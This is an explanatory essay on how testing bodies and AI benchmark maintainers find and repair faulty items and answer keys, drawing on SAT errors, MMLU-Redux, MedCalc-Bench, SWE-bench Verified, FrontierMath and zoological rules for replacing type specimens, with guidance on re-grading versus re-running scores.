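American testing bodies faced these choices in public in the early 1980s. In October 1980, 830,000 high-school students took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT college-admission test. One question showed a pyramid with a triangular base and another with a square base, and asked how many faces would be exposed if the two were joined along a triangular face. The test writers' answer was seven, because the pyramids have nine faces between them and lose two in the join. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, answered five, because two pairs of neighbouring faces line up to form single flat faces. According to Time's *Crumbling the Pyramids*,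 he built a model to prove it.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the test, accepted Lowen's answer as well as its own. The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* reports that almost 250,000 scores changed, about 30% of the total, at a cost of $110,000. A Harvard graduate student then defended a third answer, eight, which involves placing one pyramid inside the other. An ETS spokesman agreed that it was correct but refused to revise the scores again, saying the test was for ordinary students, not mathematicians. Anyone who accepts several answers has to set a limit on which ones count, preferably before seeing who would benefit.

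The pyramid question also shows that statistical flags can miss a faulty item. Wainer (1981), in *Pyramid Power*, examined the answers of almost all 830,000 students and concluded that even detailed analysis would not have exposed the mistake. Methods that flag an item when strong test-takers reject the keyed answer work only if enough of those test-takers see the error.

A question on the October 1980 SAT asked which row of numbers contained the square of one integer and the cube of a different one. The answer key gave a row with 9 and 8, but a row with 4 and 8 was also correct, because 4 is the square of −2 and 8 is the cube of 2. According to *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT*, a page on the hobby site Math Lair, ETS raised 20,000 of 87,000 scores in New York State by an average of 10 points, and between 40 and 50 more students won state scholarships as a result. The page credits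 the discovery of the error to a recent New York law that let test-takers obtain the questions and answers. Benchmark builders who keep items private to stop models from memorising them also prevent outsiders from finding errors this way.

ETS could not repair a faulty question on the SAT of 1 May 1982 by accepting another answer, because the correct answer was not among the options. The question asked how many revolutions a circle makes as it rolls around a second circle with three times its radius, before its centre returns to the start. The key was three, the ratio of the circumferences, but travelling around a circle adds one more turn, so the answer is four. Three students reported the error. Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) reports that the College Board, which sponsors the SAT, dropped the question, recalculated 300,000 mathematics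 scores and told 3,000 colleges to expect new results. The Board predicted that most scores would stay the same and that some would change by up to 10 points on the scale of 200 to 800.

Experts can disagree about what is wrong with such an item, and so about how to repair it. In *Was there One Distractor too Many?*, Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1984) found that the circle question was arguably ambiguous because it didn't specify a frame of reference, though almost nobody had noticed. An observer who turned with the line between the two centres would count three revolutions. On that reading, the College Board could have fixed the question for future use by adding a few words.

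### How a deletion changes converted scores

Testing bodies use a conversion table to put raw marks from different versions of a test, such as the SAT, on one scale. Deleting an item can make the table out of date. Dorans (1983), in *Effects on Score Distribution of Deleting an Unkeyable Item From a Test*, used real SAT data to compare leaving the item unscored with counting every response as correct, including blanks, each with and without a new conversion table. The effect on a student's score depends on the item, the rest of the test, the student's own answer and the rounding rules.

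As a simplified example, suppose each raw mark is worth 10 points on the scale and half the students earned the mark on the faulty item.

| Treatment | Change for students who had the mark | Change for students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Not scored, old table | −10 | 0 |
| Everyone credited, old table | 0 | +10 |
| Either one, with a new table that restores the old average | −5 | +5 |

With a new table, the testers' choice of treatment no longer matters. The size of the change in scores depends on how hard the item looked. If nine in ten students had earned the mark, those students would lose one point each and the others would gain nine. After rounding to the nearest 10, most students' scores would stay the same.

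Examiners are reluctant to lower anyone's score, because students and colleges may already have relied on it. Li (2003) reports in a school newspaper article, *PSAT scores raised to fix error*, that the College Board dropped a faulty PSAT question and changed only the scores that improved, almost 500,000 of them. VU Amsterdam gives examiners a similar rule of thumb, that a correction should not cause more students to fail. Benchmark maintainers shouldn't copy this. Fairness can justify letting a student keep an undeserved mark, but a model has no college place at stake, and people who use its score want to know what it can do. If maintainers only raise scores, they bias the results upward, just as they would by reviewing only failures.

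### MMLU-Redux and the platinum benchmarks

Early repairs of language-model benchmarks relied heavily on deletion. For MMLU-Redux, published in 2024, Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, or 5,700 in all. The experts sorted faults into unclear questions, unclear options, no correct answer, several correct answers and wrong answer keys. More than 9% of the sample was faulty. After adjusting for the subjects' different sizes, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions were faulty. They then compared models' scores on all questions with their scores on the sound ones. The experts also suggested correct answers, but the project did not use them to replace MMLU's keys.

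The worst subject was virology, where 57 of the 100 questions were faulty. Dropping those questions moved Llama 3.1 405B from eighth to a four-way tie for first among ten models. Gema and colleagues report a rise from 16th to first, which overstates the change because the 16th place comes from a long public leaderboard and the first place from the list of ten. Only 43 questions remain, and three questions separate first place from last, so deleting the faulty ones also removed most of the evidence about which of these models knew more virology.

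Some of the reported score changes are too large to be explained by deleting faulty questions. GPT-4's score on questions about human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%. It had failed only 9% of all the questions, so deletion could leave it failing 57% of the rest only if at least 84% of the questions were faulty. The two scores probably come from different runs, or from graders that parsed the responses differently. Scoring the same stored responses before and after a repair would isolate its effect.

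In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues revised questions from fifteen existing benchmarks, correcting wrong answer keys and removing ambiguous questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. They wanted any remaining failure to come from the model rather than the question. Because they used models' errors to decide which questions to check, they would have missed a wrong key that every model matched.

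These projects now matter mainly as precedents, because their questions are easy for current models and a cleaned copy helps only people who switch to it. Maintainers of benchmarks whose questions are expensive to write, such as FrontierMath, have since repaired more of the faulty questions instead of deleting them.

### Recomputing the keys of a medical benchmark

Repairing a medical benchmark takes doctors' time, because someone has to determine the correct answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) tried to minimise that time. They studied MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and computes a medical score, such as stroke risk. The benchmark's builders had used GPT-4 to extract values from the notes and scripts to compute the answer keys from those values. Both steps caused errors.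 GPT-4 apparently mistook a haemoglobin reading for an albumin one, and a script for scoring levels of consciousness counted one value twice. Some questions made no medical sense, such as a request to correct a patient's sodium for high blood sugar when the blood sugar was low.

They worked in three phases:

1. Five copies of an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, audited the existing keys of all 1,047 test items. At least four of the five copies rejected the key on 279 items, or 26.6%.
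2. Five copies recomputed each answer from the notes and the question, without seeing the key. They could look up formulas, run code, or respond "N/A" if the notes lacked the necessary information. They reached sufficient agreement on 887 items. On 220 of these the new answer differed from the key by more than 5%, and on another 66 it was "N/A". Together these make up 27.3% of the test set.
3. Three physicians recomputed 50 items chosen from those with the largest disagreements, one physician per item and in most cases without seeing either answer. They agreed with the recomputed answer on 37 items and with the original key on 10.

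These results support replacing the old keys, but only with human review. On about a quarter of the most disputed items, automatic replacement would have installed an answer the physician rejected. Five copies of one model can also misread an item in the same way, and a vote among them won't reveal the error. The 50 items are not a random sample, so the 74% agreement can't be taken as the accuracy of the new keys overall.

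Ye and colleagues also suggest keeping unanswerable questions and changing the key to "N/A" instead of deleting them. This preserves the number of items and rewards a model for identifying questions it lacks the information to answer. But it changes what the benchmark measures. Maintainers also have to revise the instructions to state that "N/A" is an allowed answer, then collect new responses.

Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 items with the original keys, and 16 to 23 points higher with the revised keys. Both sets of scores use the same responses, so the increase comes entirely from the keys. Some of it may be undeserved, because most of the new keys come from an AI model whose mistakes the tested models may share. The 887 items also exclude 160 for which the copies of Gemini did not produce an agreed answer, and these are probably harder than average.

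Wrong keys can do further damage if developers train on them, and correcting the benchmark afterwards does not fix a model that has already learned from them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching the original keys and the other for matching the recomputed ones. Both started at 28% on the physicians' 50 items. Late in training, the copy trained on the original keys averaged 38.4%, while the copy trained on the recomputed keys averaged 51.9%.

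### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by removing faulty tasks from SWE-bench. The original benchmark, from 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, and many of the tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected valid solutions. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. For its audit of 138 tasks, it chose those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and gave each to at least six engineers. If one of them reported a fault, another team checked it. Of the audited tasks, 59.4% had material faults:

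- In 35.5%, the tests demand a particular implementation that the description does not require.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% have miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% error rate applies to the 138 audited tasks and can't be extended to all 500, because a test that rejects correct work usually makes a model fail, which puts the task among the 138. The roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362 tasks.

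Engineers could have repaired many of the 82 faulty tasks by relaxing the tests or completing the descriptions. OpenAI decided to stop reporting scores on the benchmark because models had also seen its contents in training. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much they revealed. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the description and the fix when given only a task's identification number. Deleting the faulty tasks would not have removed this problem, because the models had seen the remaining tasks in training too.

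On 23 February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, as a replacement. It gave evidence that contamination was rarer there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word, but it presented no comparable audit of the tests. OpenAI later audited the benchmark itself and estimated that about 30% of it was broken. It withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*: "We retract our earlier recommendation ..." It also asked the wider evaluation community to develop new benchmarks.

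The recommendation lasted less than five months, and a small audit in February could have prevented it. If engineers had checked 100 random tasks and found 30 broken, the 95% confidence interval for the share of broken tasks in the whole benchmark would have been 22% to 40%.

### When to repair and when to retire

A high error rate is a weaker reason to retire a benchmark than it seems. To repair one, maintainers have to audit every item and fix the faulty share, *e*. To replace it, they have to write a full set of new items and audit those as well, because the new ones will have faults of their own. If the two audits cost about the same, repair is cheaper whenever

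*e* × (cost of repairing one item) < (cost of writing one item)

Repairing the 42% of FrontierMath problems that are faulty would cost less than replacing the whole benchmark, unless fixing a problem cost more than 2.4 times as much as writing a new one.

Even a cheap repair is worthwhile only if the repaired items are still informative. A reasonable rule is to repair a benchmark if the inequality holds, models have not learned its answers, and the best models still fail a useful number of its sound items. Otherwise maintainers should stop using it to test new models, though they may still want to correct the answer key once so that people can reinterpret earlier results. FrontierMath met all three conditions better than SWE-bench Verified because its problems are mostly unpublished and expensive to write.

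A serious objection to this rule is that it treats faults as separate accidents, when many of them come from how the benchmark was built. SWE-bench grades every solution with tests that programmers wrote to check one particular code change. Three engineers reviewed each task in 2024, and at least 16.4% of the tasks they kept were still faulty. Another round of repairs might have left a similar share, while a new benchmark could use tests written to judge any solution.

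Repair can also take so long that the test becomes too easy to distinguish the best models. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which leaves about five problems on which a better model could outscore it. The experts who repaired Tier 4 could have spent that time writing harder problems.

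## How taxonomy replaces a misidentified type specimen

Zoologists have formal rules for replacing a misidentified type specimen, the preserved animal that fixes which species a name belongs to. Sometimes a re-examination shows that the type belongs to a different species from the one everybody calls by that name. Either the name then moves to the type's species, or it stays where it is and a new specimen becomes the type. Similarly, the maintainers of a benchmark with a faulty reference item can either keep the item or replace it to preserve what people take the score to mean.

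### What a type fixes

The International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature maintains the code that governs the scientific names of animals. Under the code's *Article 61. Principle of Typification*, the type is the "objective standard of reference" for a name. Zoologists may redraw the boundaries of a species, but the name stays with whichever group contains the type. If they split one species into two, the one that contains the type keeps the name and the other needs a different one.

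A type doesn't have to be typical of its species. It can be a juvenile or a damaged skin, as long as zoologists can tell which species it belongs to. The type of a genus is one of its species, and it doesn't have to be typical either. Under the ICZN's *Article 67. General provisions*, calling a species "a typical example" of a genus does not make it the type.

### The rules for replacing a type

Zoologists call a replacement type a neotype. Under ICZN's *Article 75. Neotypes*, any author may designate one if the original appears to be lost and the name needs a type to settle which species it refers to, but not as a matter of routine. The author must publish the reasons for thinking the original is lost, the steps taken to find it and the features that distinguish the species. The new specimen must agree with the surviving evidence about the old one, come from as near as practicable to the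 same place and belong to an institution that lets researchers study it.

If the original survives but belongs to the wrong species, an author can't replace it alone. Article 75.6 covers this case, and the Commission's notices in ICZN's *The Bulletin of Zoological Nomenclature* (2013) fill in the later steps:

1. If moving the name would threaten stability, the author keeps using it in its accustomed sense.
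2. The author asks the Commission to set the type aside and designate a neotype that fits that sense.
3. The Commission publishes the application and invites comments, including alternative solutions.
4. Its members vote, eight months after publication or later, and publish the ruling as an "Opinion".

By default, the name follows the specimen. But ICZN's *Article 81. Use of the Plenary Power* lets the Commission depart from the code in a particular case where the ordinary rules would disturb stability or cause confusion. ICZN's *Article 82. Status of case under consideration* requires everyone to keep to the prevailing usage from when the Commission announces that it has received a case until it publishes the ruling.

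Authors have more freedom when they find that someone misidentified the type species of a genus. ICZN's *Article 70. Identification of the type species* lets them choose either the species the original author named or the one that author actually had, whichever better serves stability. If they choose the second, they must cite both names so that readers can see the correction.

The article's example is the beetle genus *Quedius*. Its type was a beetle that Gravenhorst had misidentified in 1802 as *Staphylinus tristis*, a species that belongs to a different tribe. In 1996 the Commission changed the type to *S. levicollis*, the species Gravenhorst actually had, so *Quedius* kept its usual meaning. Under the present code, an author could make this change without asking the Commission.

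The botanical code similarly lets botanists propose to conserve a plant name with a different type from the one its author designated. The code lists the accepted replacements, called conserved types, in its appendices. If a name's type conflicts with long and widespread usage, botanists may not apply the name as the type implies unless a proposal to resolve the conflict has been rejected. Specialist committees examine each proposal, and an International Botanical Congress makes the final decision.

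### A bug and two rattlesnakes

The zoological code illustrates Article 75.6 with *Aradus caucasicus*, a bug that Kolenati named in 1857. Kerzhner and Heiss found that its only surviving type specimen belonged to another species. In 1993 they proposed a neotype so that both species could keep their usual names. The Commission agreed the following year in Opinion 1783.

Rafinesque named a small North American rattlesnake *catenatus* in 1818 from a single specimen, which he thought came from the prairies of the Upper Missouri. Zoologists later used this name for the eastern of two species and *tergeminus*, a name from 1822, for the western one. In 2008 Holycross and colleagues checked the collector's travel account and found that he had caught Rafinesque's snake in what is now Nebraska, where only the western species lives. The specimen no longer existed, but its origin showed that the older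 name, *catenatus*, belonged to the western species.

| Snake | Name in use | Name under the ordinary rules | Name after the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | *catenatus* | *messasaugus* | *catenatus* |
| Western | *tergeminus* | *catenatus* | *tergeminus* |

Under the ordinary rules, the eastern snake would have taken a name that nobody had used as valid since 1899. Worse, *catenatus* would have stayed in use for a different snake, so readers would have had to check the date of each work to know which snake the name meant. About 1,400 works had used the two names since 1895, according to *Crotalinus catenatus Rafinesque, 1818 (currently Sistrurus catenatus) and Crotalus tergeminus* (Crother, Savage and Holycross, 2011).

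Crother and colleagues asked the Commission to make an exception and designate a snake from Ohio as the type of *catenatus*, because an ordinary neotype would have to come from near the original collection site, where the wrong species lives. For *tergeminus*, whose original specimens had almost certainly burned in a fire at P. T. Barnum's museum in 1851, they proposed a snake from Kansas.

ICZN's *Opinion 2328 (Case 3571)* (2013) records that the Commission approved both neotypes by 22 votes to 1. One member, Bouchet, abstained. He supported the aim but thought it "highly anachronistic" to choose specimens without DNA data when zoologists could easily collect fresh ones. Rosenberg voted in favour but complained that the application did not state how to tell the two species apart.

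### A request that the Commission refused

Montagu described *Murex tubercularis*, a small sea snail from the coast of southern England, in 1803. His description was brief, had no illustration and left out the most useful feature, the part of the shell grown as a larva. In 1978 Marshall chose a whitish shell from Montagu's collection as the type. Cecalupo and Robba (2011), in *Murex tubercularis Montagu, 1803 (currently Cerithiopsis tubercularis; Mollusca, Gastropoda, CERITHIOPSIDAE)*, reported that what was left of its larval shell hardly agreed with Marshall's description and didn't fit the species that zoologists call by this name. They asked the Commission to replace the type with a better-preserved shell in London, which might also have been one of Montagu's.

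The Commission refused by 21 votes to 3. ICZN's *Opinion 2329 (Case 3532)* (2014) reports that several members objected because the name probably covers several species that look almost alike, and nobody had yet done the anatomical and genetic work to separate them. They said the London shell would not show which of these species the name belongs to, so a new type should be a specimen with a known DNA sequence.

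Rosenberg and Bouchet added that Marshall's whitish shell was apparently never part of the material Montagu based the name on. In that case, it had already lost its status under the ordinary rules, and any zoologist could designate a neotype without the Commission's help. Kojima asked why the usual meaning of the name mattered to anyone but specialists in these snails. The ruling left the question open for a better proposal.

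### Stability against the historical record

The Commission sometimes conserves a usage even when members believe the historical evidence is against it. The giant tortoise of Aldabra, an atoll in the Indian Ocean, had a familiar name, *gigantea*, and a neotype from 2006. Then researchers in Paris identified an old specimen as the probable original type. Under Article 75.8, a rediscovered type replaces the neotype unless the Commission decides otherwise. In this case, the replacement would have given the tortoise a much less familiar name.

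The case took almost five years and attracted 83 published comments, the most the Commission had ever received. Members voted 19 to 4 to keep the neotype. Krell found it "painful from a scholarly perspective" to disregard historical facts, but voted in favour because the species mattered to conservation and even to politics. Grygier pointed to laws that protect the tortoise. Stys voted against and objected that many supporters had ignored the code and the historical literature.

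Legal documents had also influenced an earlier ruling. According to its website, the ICZN in 2000 approved the names that existing lists of protected animals used for two Australian monitor lizards, so that nobody had to revise the lists.

### The Asian elephant

The best-known case of a misidentified type is less clear than its publicity suggested. The Linnean Society's *Asian elephant lost and found* (2013) announced that the type specimen of the Asian elephant was an African elephant. The specimen, a foetus in alcohol, once belonged to Albertus Seba, a Dutch apothecary. In the primary paper, *Resolution of the type material of the Asian elephant, Elephas maximus* (2014), Cappellini and colleagues identified it from its anatomy, ancient DNA and proteins.

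Linnaeus cited several earlier descriptions when he named *Elephas maximus* in 1758, rather than choosing a single type. Under ICZN's *Article 72. General provisions*, specimens that an author includes by citing other books also count as original material, so the name had several types at once. One was a skeleton in Florence, which Cappellini and colleagues confirmed was an Asian elephant and made the sole type. They didn't need a ruling from the Commission because any author may select one specimen from the original set.

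The skeleton almost certainly belongs to Hansken, a performing elephant who died in Florence in 1655. A 17th-century visitor noted that some of its ribs were wooden replacements. Although the skeleton is an unusual representative of wild Asian elephants, it shows which species the name refers to.

Witteveen and Müller-Wille (2020), in *Of elephants and errors*, doubt that the DNA evidence changed much. Seba had called the foetus African in 1734, and specialists had long known that Linnaeus put both kinds of elephant into one species. Choosing the Florence skeleton required only evidence that it was a better candidate than the foetus. Still, having a single type removes an ambiguity that might have caused trouble later.

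If Linnaeus had chosen the foetus as his only type, the name *Elephas maximus* would have belonged to the African species from the start, and everyone who used it for Asian elephants would have been mistaken.

### Keeping the item or keeping the meaning

None of these zoologists wrote about AI, so applying their rules to benchmarks is an inference. Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can do software tasks that take an expert eight hours, and the developer uses one reference task as the anchor for that level. The developer later learns that experts finish the task in one hour.

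If the developer keeps the task as its reference, "eight-hour ability" will come to mean the ability to do a one-hour task, and much weaker models will trigger the safeguards. To keep the original meaning, the developer has to find another task that really takes eight hours, which is the equivalent of designating a neotype. The old task can stay in the benchmark with a label of one hour, just as a rejected type can stay in the museum as a specimen of the species it actually belongs to.

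Stability can therefore be a misleading argument for leaving a benchmark alone. Zoologists who appeal to stability replace the specimen to protect the way people use a name. A maintainer who leaves wrong answer keys in place so that new scores remain comparable with old ones keeps the faulty items and lets people misread the scores. People who read that a model scored 80% on an arithmetic benchmark assume it solves about 80% of such problems. Maintainers have to repair or replace the faulty items to preserve that meaning.

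Sometimes it makes more sense to keep the items. A developer may want to know only whether this month's model does better than last month's on exactly the same test, and any revision would interrupt the series. The developer can keep the old version for that purpose if it has a separate name. As the rattlesnake case shows, if the benchmark's contents changed but its name didn't, readers would have to work out from the date what each score meant.

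### Why an answer key is different

The comparison with taxonomy works less well for answer keys. A type fixes a name by stipulation, and the ICZN describes naming as a "quasi-legal process", not a scientific test of alternatives. The answers in a key are true or false whatever anyone decides. For example, a vote to keep the SAT's wrong answer to the rolling-circle question would not have made it correct.

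Other parts of a benchmark do rest on convention, and for these a ruling can be enough.

| Part of a benchmark | What makes it right | Can maintainers settle it by decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero point of an ability scale | Convention | Yes |
| What counts as a "hard" item | The published definition | Yes |
| Intended reading of an ambiguous question | The wording of the question | Yes, if they rewrite the question |
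| Time that an expert needs for a task | How long experts actually take | No |
| Answer to a clear question | Mathematics or other facts | No |

The third row needs some care because zoologists can look up a ruling before they use a name, but a model has only the question. If maintainers decide on one intended reading of an ambiguous question but record it only in their own files, they will keep marking reasonable answers wrong.

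Anyone who wants to keep a key they know is wrong needs a different defence from the Commission's. They would have to present the score as agreement with a fixed set of stored answers, some of them false, and not as accuracy. They would also have to show that the errors don't matter for the comparison people want to make. Random errors in 3% of the keys narrow the gap between a perfect model and a guessing one by 3 points, which may be tolerable for a rough comparison, but errors in 42% would narrow it by 42 points. Metrologists sometimes keep a conventional value for continuity, but they say openly that it is conventional.

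### What benchmark maintainers could borrow

The Commission's procedure is easier to apply to benchmarks than its rulings are. It gives a named body the power to decide. Benchmarks usually have only their maintainers, who can ignore a report of errors, as the critic of SWE-Bench Pro discovered. In the rattlesnake, snail and tortoise cases, the people who applied for a change had no vote on it. A panel for benchmarks could similarly exclude employees of any company whose models the benchmark ranks.

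An application to such a panel would identify the item, give evidence of the fault and propose a replacement. Commissioners' complaints suggest that it should also include a worked solution or a source that a later auditor can check, much as Bouchet wanted DNA data. The snail case shows the risk of replacing one doubtful reference with another, which Ye and colleagues also faced when they recomputed the answer keys of a medical benchmark. When the right answer is still unknown, maintainers can leave the item unscored until there is better evidence.

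Many faults can be fixed without a panel. Cappellini and colleagues solved the elephant problem by choosing a sound specimen from the original material. Similarly, the maintainers of a test with several anchors can often drop the bad one and rely on the rest. A typing error in an answer key needs only a correction and a note giving both the old and new answers, as Article 70 requires for a misidentified type species.

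Public comment is harder to arrange for benchmarks because maintainers keep many test questions secret, whereas zoologists can examine a neotype in a museum. Maintainers could show disputed items to a few outside experts under a confidentiality agreement and publish the reasons for each decision in general terms. The Commission publishes its members' votes by name in its Opinions, along with any objections they submitted, so later applicants can see what a better proposal would need.

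The rule that prevailing usage stands until the ruling is the riskiest part to copy. The rattlesnake case lasted more than two years, and the delay did little harm because everybody knew which snakes the names meant. A benchmark could be obsolete in that time. Epoch AI took about a month to release a corrected version of FrontierMath after publicly announcing errors in it. Even a month matters if wrong answer keys are making a dangerous model look safe. A more cautious interim rule for such tests would apply the safeguards if either the old or the proposed keys put the model over the threshold.

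## Re-grading, re-running and versioning scores

When maintainers correct a benchmark, its published scores still describe the old version. If the correction changes anything the models read, maintainers have to re-run the models to collect new responses. Otherwise, they can re-grade the responses they have stored, using the corrected key or grader.

### Choosing between the two

| What the correction changes | What to do with the old scores |
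|---|---|
| Only the answer key, the grader or the way marks are added up | Re-grade the stored responses |
| The question, its background material, the instructions or the tools | Re-run every model on the affected items |
| Nothing yet, because the right answer is unsettled | Leave the item unscored and report the number of items with and without it |
| Either of the first two, but the responses are missing or unusable and the model has been withdrawn | Keep the old score and label it with the old version |

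Maintainers can still compare a withdrawn model with newer models on the items that didn't change, if they kept its score on each item.

Xiao and Cai (2026) make the same distinction in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*. They audited nine public benchmarks in which a model applies written rules, such as tax instructions or baggage fees, to specific cases.

In RuleArena Tax, a model fills in tax forms and works out what somebody owes. On one line the taxpayer subtracts credits from tax and enters zero if the result is negative, but the program that computed the answer key left out the zero. In one case this turned a debt of $703 into a refund of $387. Restoring the zero changed 27 of the 300 keys, and Xiao and Cai re-graded the stored responses of three models:

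| Model | Correct, old key | Correct, new key | Marks gained | Marks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT6 Luna | 241 | 261 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 | 25 | 0 |

Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 cases to 4. Haiku lost only one mark, for an answer that had matched the wrong key through a different miscalculation.

A faulty grader did more damage in LegalBench, a collection of legal tests. One of its tasks also asks for a tax amount, and the grader deleted decimal points before reading the number, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected it. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. Fixing both faults raised the three models' scores from 8 or 9 correct answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91, and moved Luna from first place to last.

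Re-grading can also lower scores. The grader for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, excluded questions without a valid answer from a model's average. Gemma gave no valid answer to 53 of the 285 questions. When Xiao and Cai counted these as zero, Gemma's score fell from 58.0% to 47.2%, while Haiku, which had answered every question, stayed at 58.6%.

Other faults in the audit require new responses. One LegalBench question asks whether a woman owes $24,056, but the accompanying excerpt of the law omits the tax rates. Adding the rates changes the question. The baggage rules in RuleArena Airline don't specify which bags get the free allowance, and the same trip can cost $1,019 or $949 depending on the choice. Telling the model to find the cheapest arrangement would resolve this, but old responses can't show how a model would have followed that instruction.

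Some items have no defensible reference answer yet. The test set of PolicyGuardBench, which asks whether an agent broke a policy, contains 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input loses at least 61 of the 11,545 marks. The conflict doesn't show which labels are wrong, and Xiao and Cai did not assign new ones. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged several collections of harmful and harmless add-ons for AI agents. They excluded 34 add-ons with conflicting labels from scoring and kept them for later checks.

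Xiao and Cai relied on AI models to help compare sources and had no legal or tax experts, so their cases show how such faults work but don't establish how common they are.

### Corrections that need both

A single correction can require re-grading one task and re-running another. OpenExempt tests whether models can work out how much property a bankrupt person can protect from creditors, and it gives them the answers from one task as solved steps in later tasks. Correcting those answers changes the first task's key, so its old responses can be re-graded, but it also changes the later tasks' questions, which models must answer again. Xiao and Cai collected new responses to 69 cases from an adapted version of a later task, with the old steps and with corrected ones. With the corrected steps, Haiku's correct answers rose from 50 to 68 and Luna's from 66 to 68, while Gemma's fell from 65 to 64.

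Changing the rules an agent is given can require a re-run, even if the answer key stays the same. SOP-Bench tests whether agents follow company procedures. Its maintainers changed the rule for choosing a penalty for referral abuse because the stored answers did not always fit the old one. For one account, the old rule leads to no action and the new one to closure. The maintainers call the change a clarification, but an agent that correctly followed the old wording would still fail on that account.

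*SciCode-Verified* (2026) measured how much re-grading misses when a revision changes both tests and task descriptions. For a scientific-programming benchmark, it compared old code graded under the corrected tests with new code written from the corrected descriptions. Re-grading alone recovered only 20 to 35% of each model's gain on individual steps. In 16 subproblems, the correction had changed what a function should accept or return, so some old code that had passed now failed only because it used the old format.

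### Epoch AI's correction of January 2026

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page records a small correction that used both methods, a few months before the benchmark's large revision. On 23 January 2026, Epoch AI announced faults in two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI re-graded the stored solutions. GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort had solved it.

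The other problem had an error in its statement. Epoch AI corrected the statement and re-ran only this problem, on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at the "high" setting solved it.

Tier 4 has 48 private problems, and the cut-off excluded every model that had solved four or fewer. A model that had solved four and could also have solved the corrected problem is still scored at 8.3% when its score should be 10.4%. This probably happened rarely, if at all, since most of the stronger models failed the problem too. If a model at that level has an 8% chance of solving it, the expected loss is under 0.2 percentage points. But the omission can only lower the scores of models below the cut-off, so it slightly widens the gap between weak and strong models.

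The cut-off would be much riskier in a large revision, because it uses scores from the faulty version to decide which models to re-run, and a model may have scored low because of the faults. In *SciCode-Verified*, re-grading alone raised DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview from 6 solved problems to 19. Maintainers who can't re-run every model could re-run a few randomly chosen ones below the cut-off, and abandon it if any of their scores rise. This would take little compute for one FrontierMath problem, since Epoch AI limits each attempt to a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

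When a question and its answer key disagree, maintainers can sometimes avoid a re-run by correcting the key and re-grading the existing answers. In the same update, Epoch AI reworded a misstated public problem, although several models had correctly answered the original wording. It could have changed the key to match their answer and re-graded. It left the scores unchanged because its public problems are only illustrations.

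### Comparing two versions item by item

To find out what a revision did to scores, maintainers score the same models on both versions and compare the marks on each item. Let dᵢ be the new mark on item i minus the old one, so that it is +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Over N items, the change in the score is the average of these differences, d̄, and its standard error is

SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (N(N − 1)) )

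Haiku gained 16 marks and lost one on the 300 tax cases, a rise of 15/300, or 5.0 points. The squared differences from the average add up to 17 − 300 × 0.05² = 16.25. The standard error is therefore √(16.25 / (300 × 299)), or 1.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from 2.4 to 7.6 points.

An analyst with only the two totals might treat them as results from unrelated tests. The standard error would then be 3.7 points and the interval −2.2 to 12.2, which is too wide to rule out zero effect. The paired calculation is more precise because a model tends to get the same items right on both versions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommend paired calculations for comparing two models, and the second calls the gain in precision "free".

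The interval applies to similar tax cases in general. On these 300 cases, the change is exactly 5 points because the responses are the same. A re-run adds another source of error, since a model can answer the same question differently on another attempt. To avoid mistaking this variation for an effect of the revision, maintainers should re-run both versions with the same settings and number of attempts.

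*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) corrects a benchmark of 690 office tasks, such as booking meetings and sending emails in a simulated workplace. The same GPT-4 model completed 49% of the tasks on the old version and 57% on the corrected one.

Some corrections affect only the grading. A model that drew a chart up to 30 November used to fail if the key's chart ended on the 29th, although the data and the picture were the same. Other corrections change the prompts, some of which said "more than" when the key assumed "less than". At least 56 tasks have new wording or a new key, and the total is between 90 and 95 if it includes other fixes that let correct work pass. Styles and Miller also rewrote the tool descriptions, which models receive with every task, so re-grading old responses would not have been enough.

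GPT-4's published score from 2024 was lower still, at 43%. The re-run on the old tasks probably scored 6 points higher because it used a newer method of calling tools. The best model of 2026, Claude Fable 5, completes 97.7%. That is more than double the published 43%, but 1.7 times GPT-4's 57% on the corrected tasks. Even the smaller ratio may overstate progress, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and newer models may have seen them in training.

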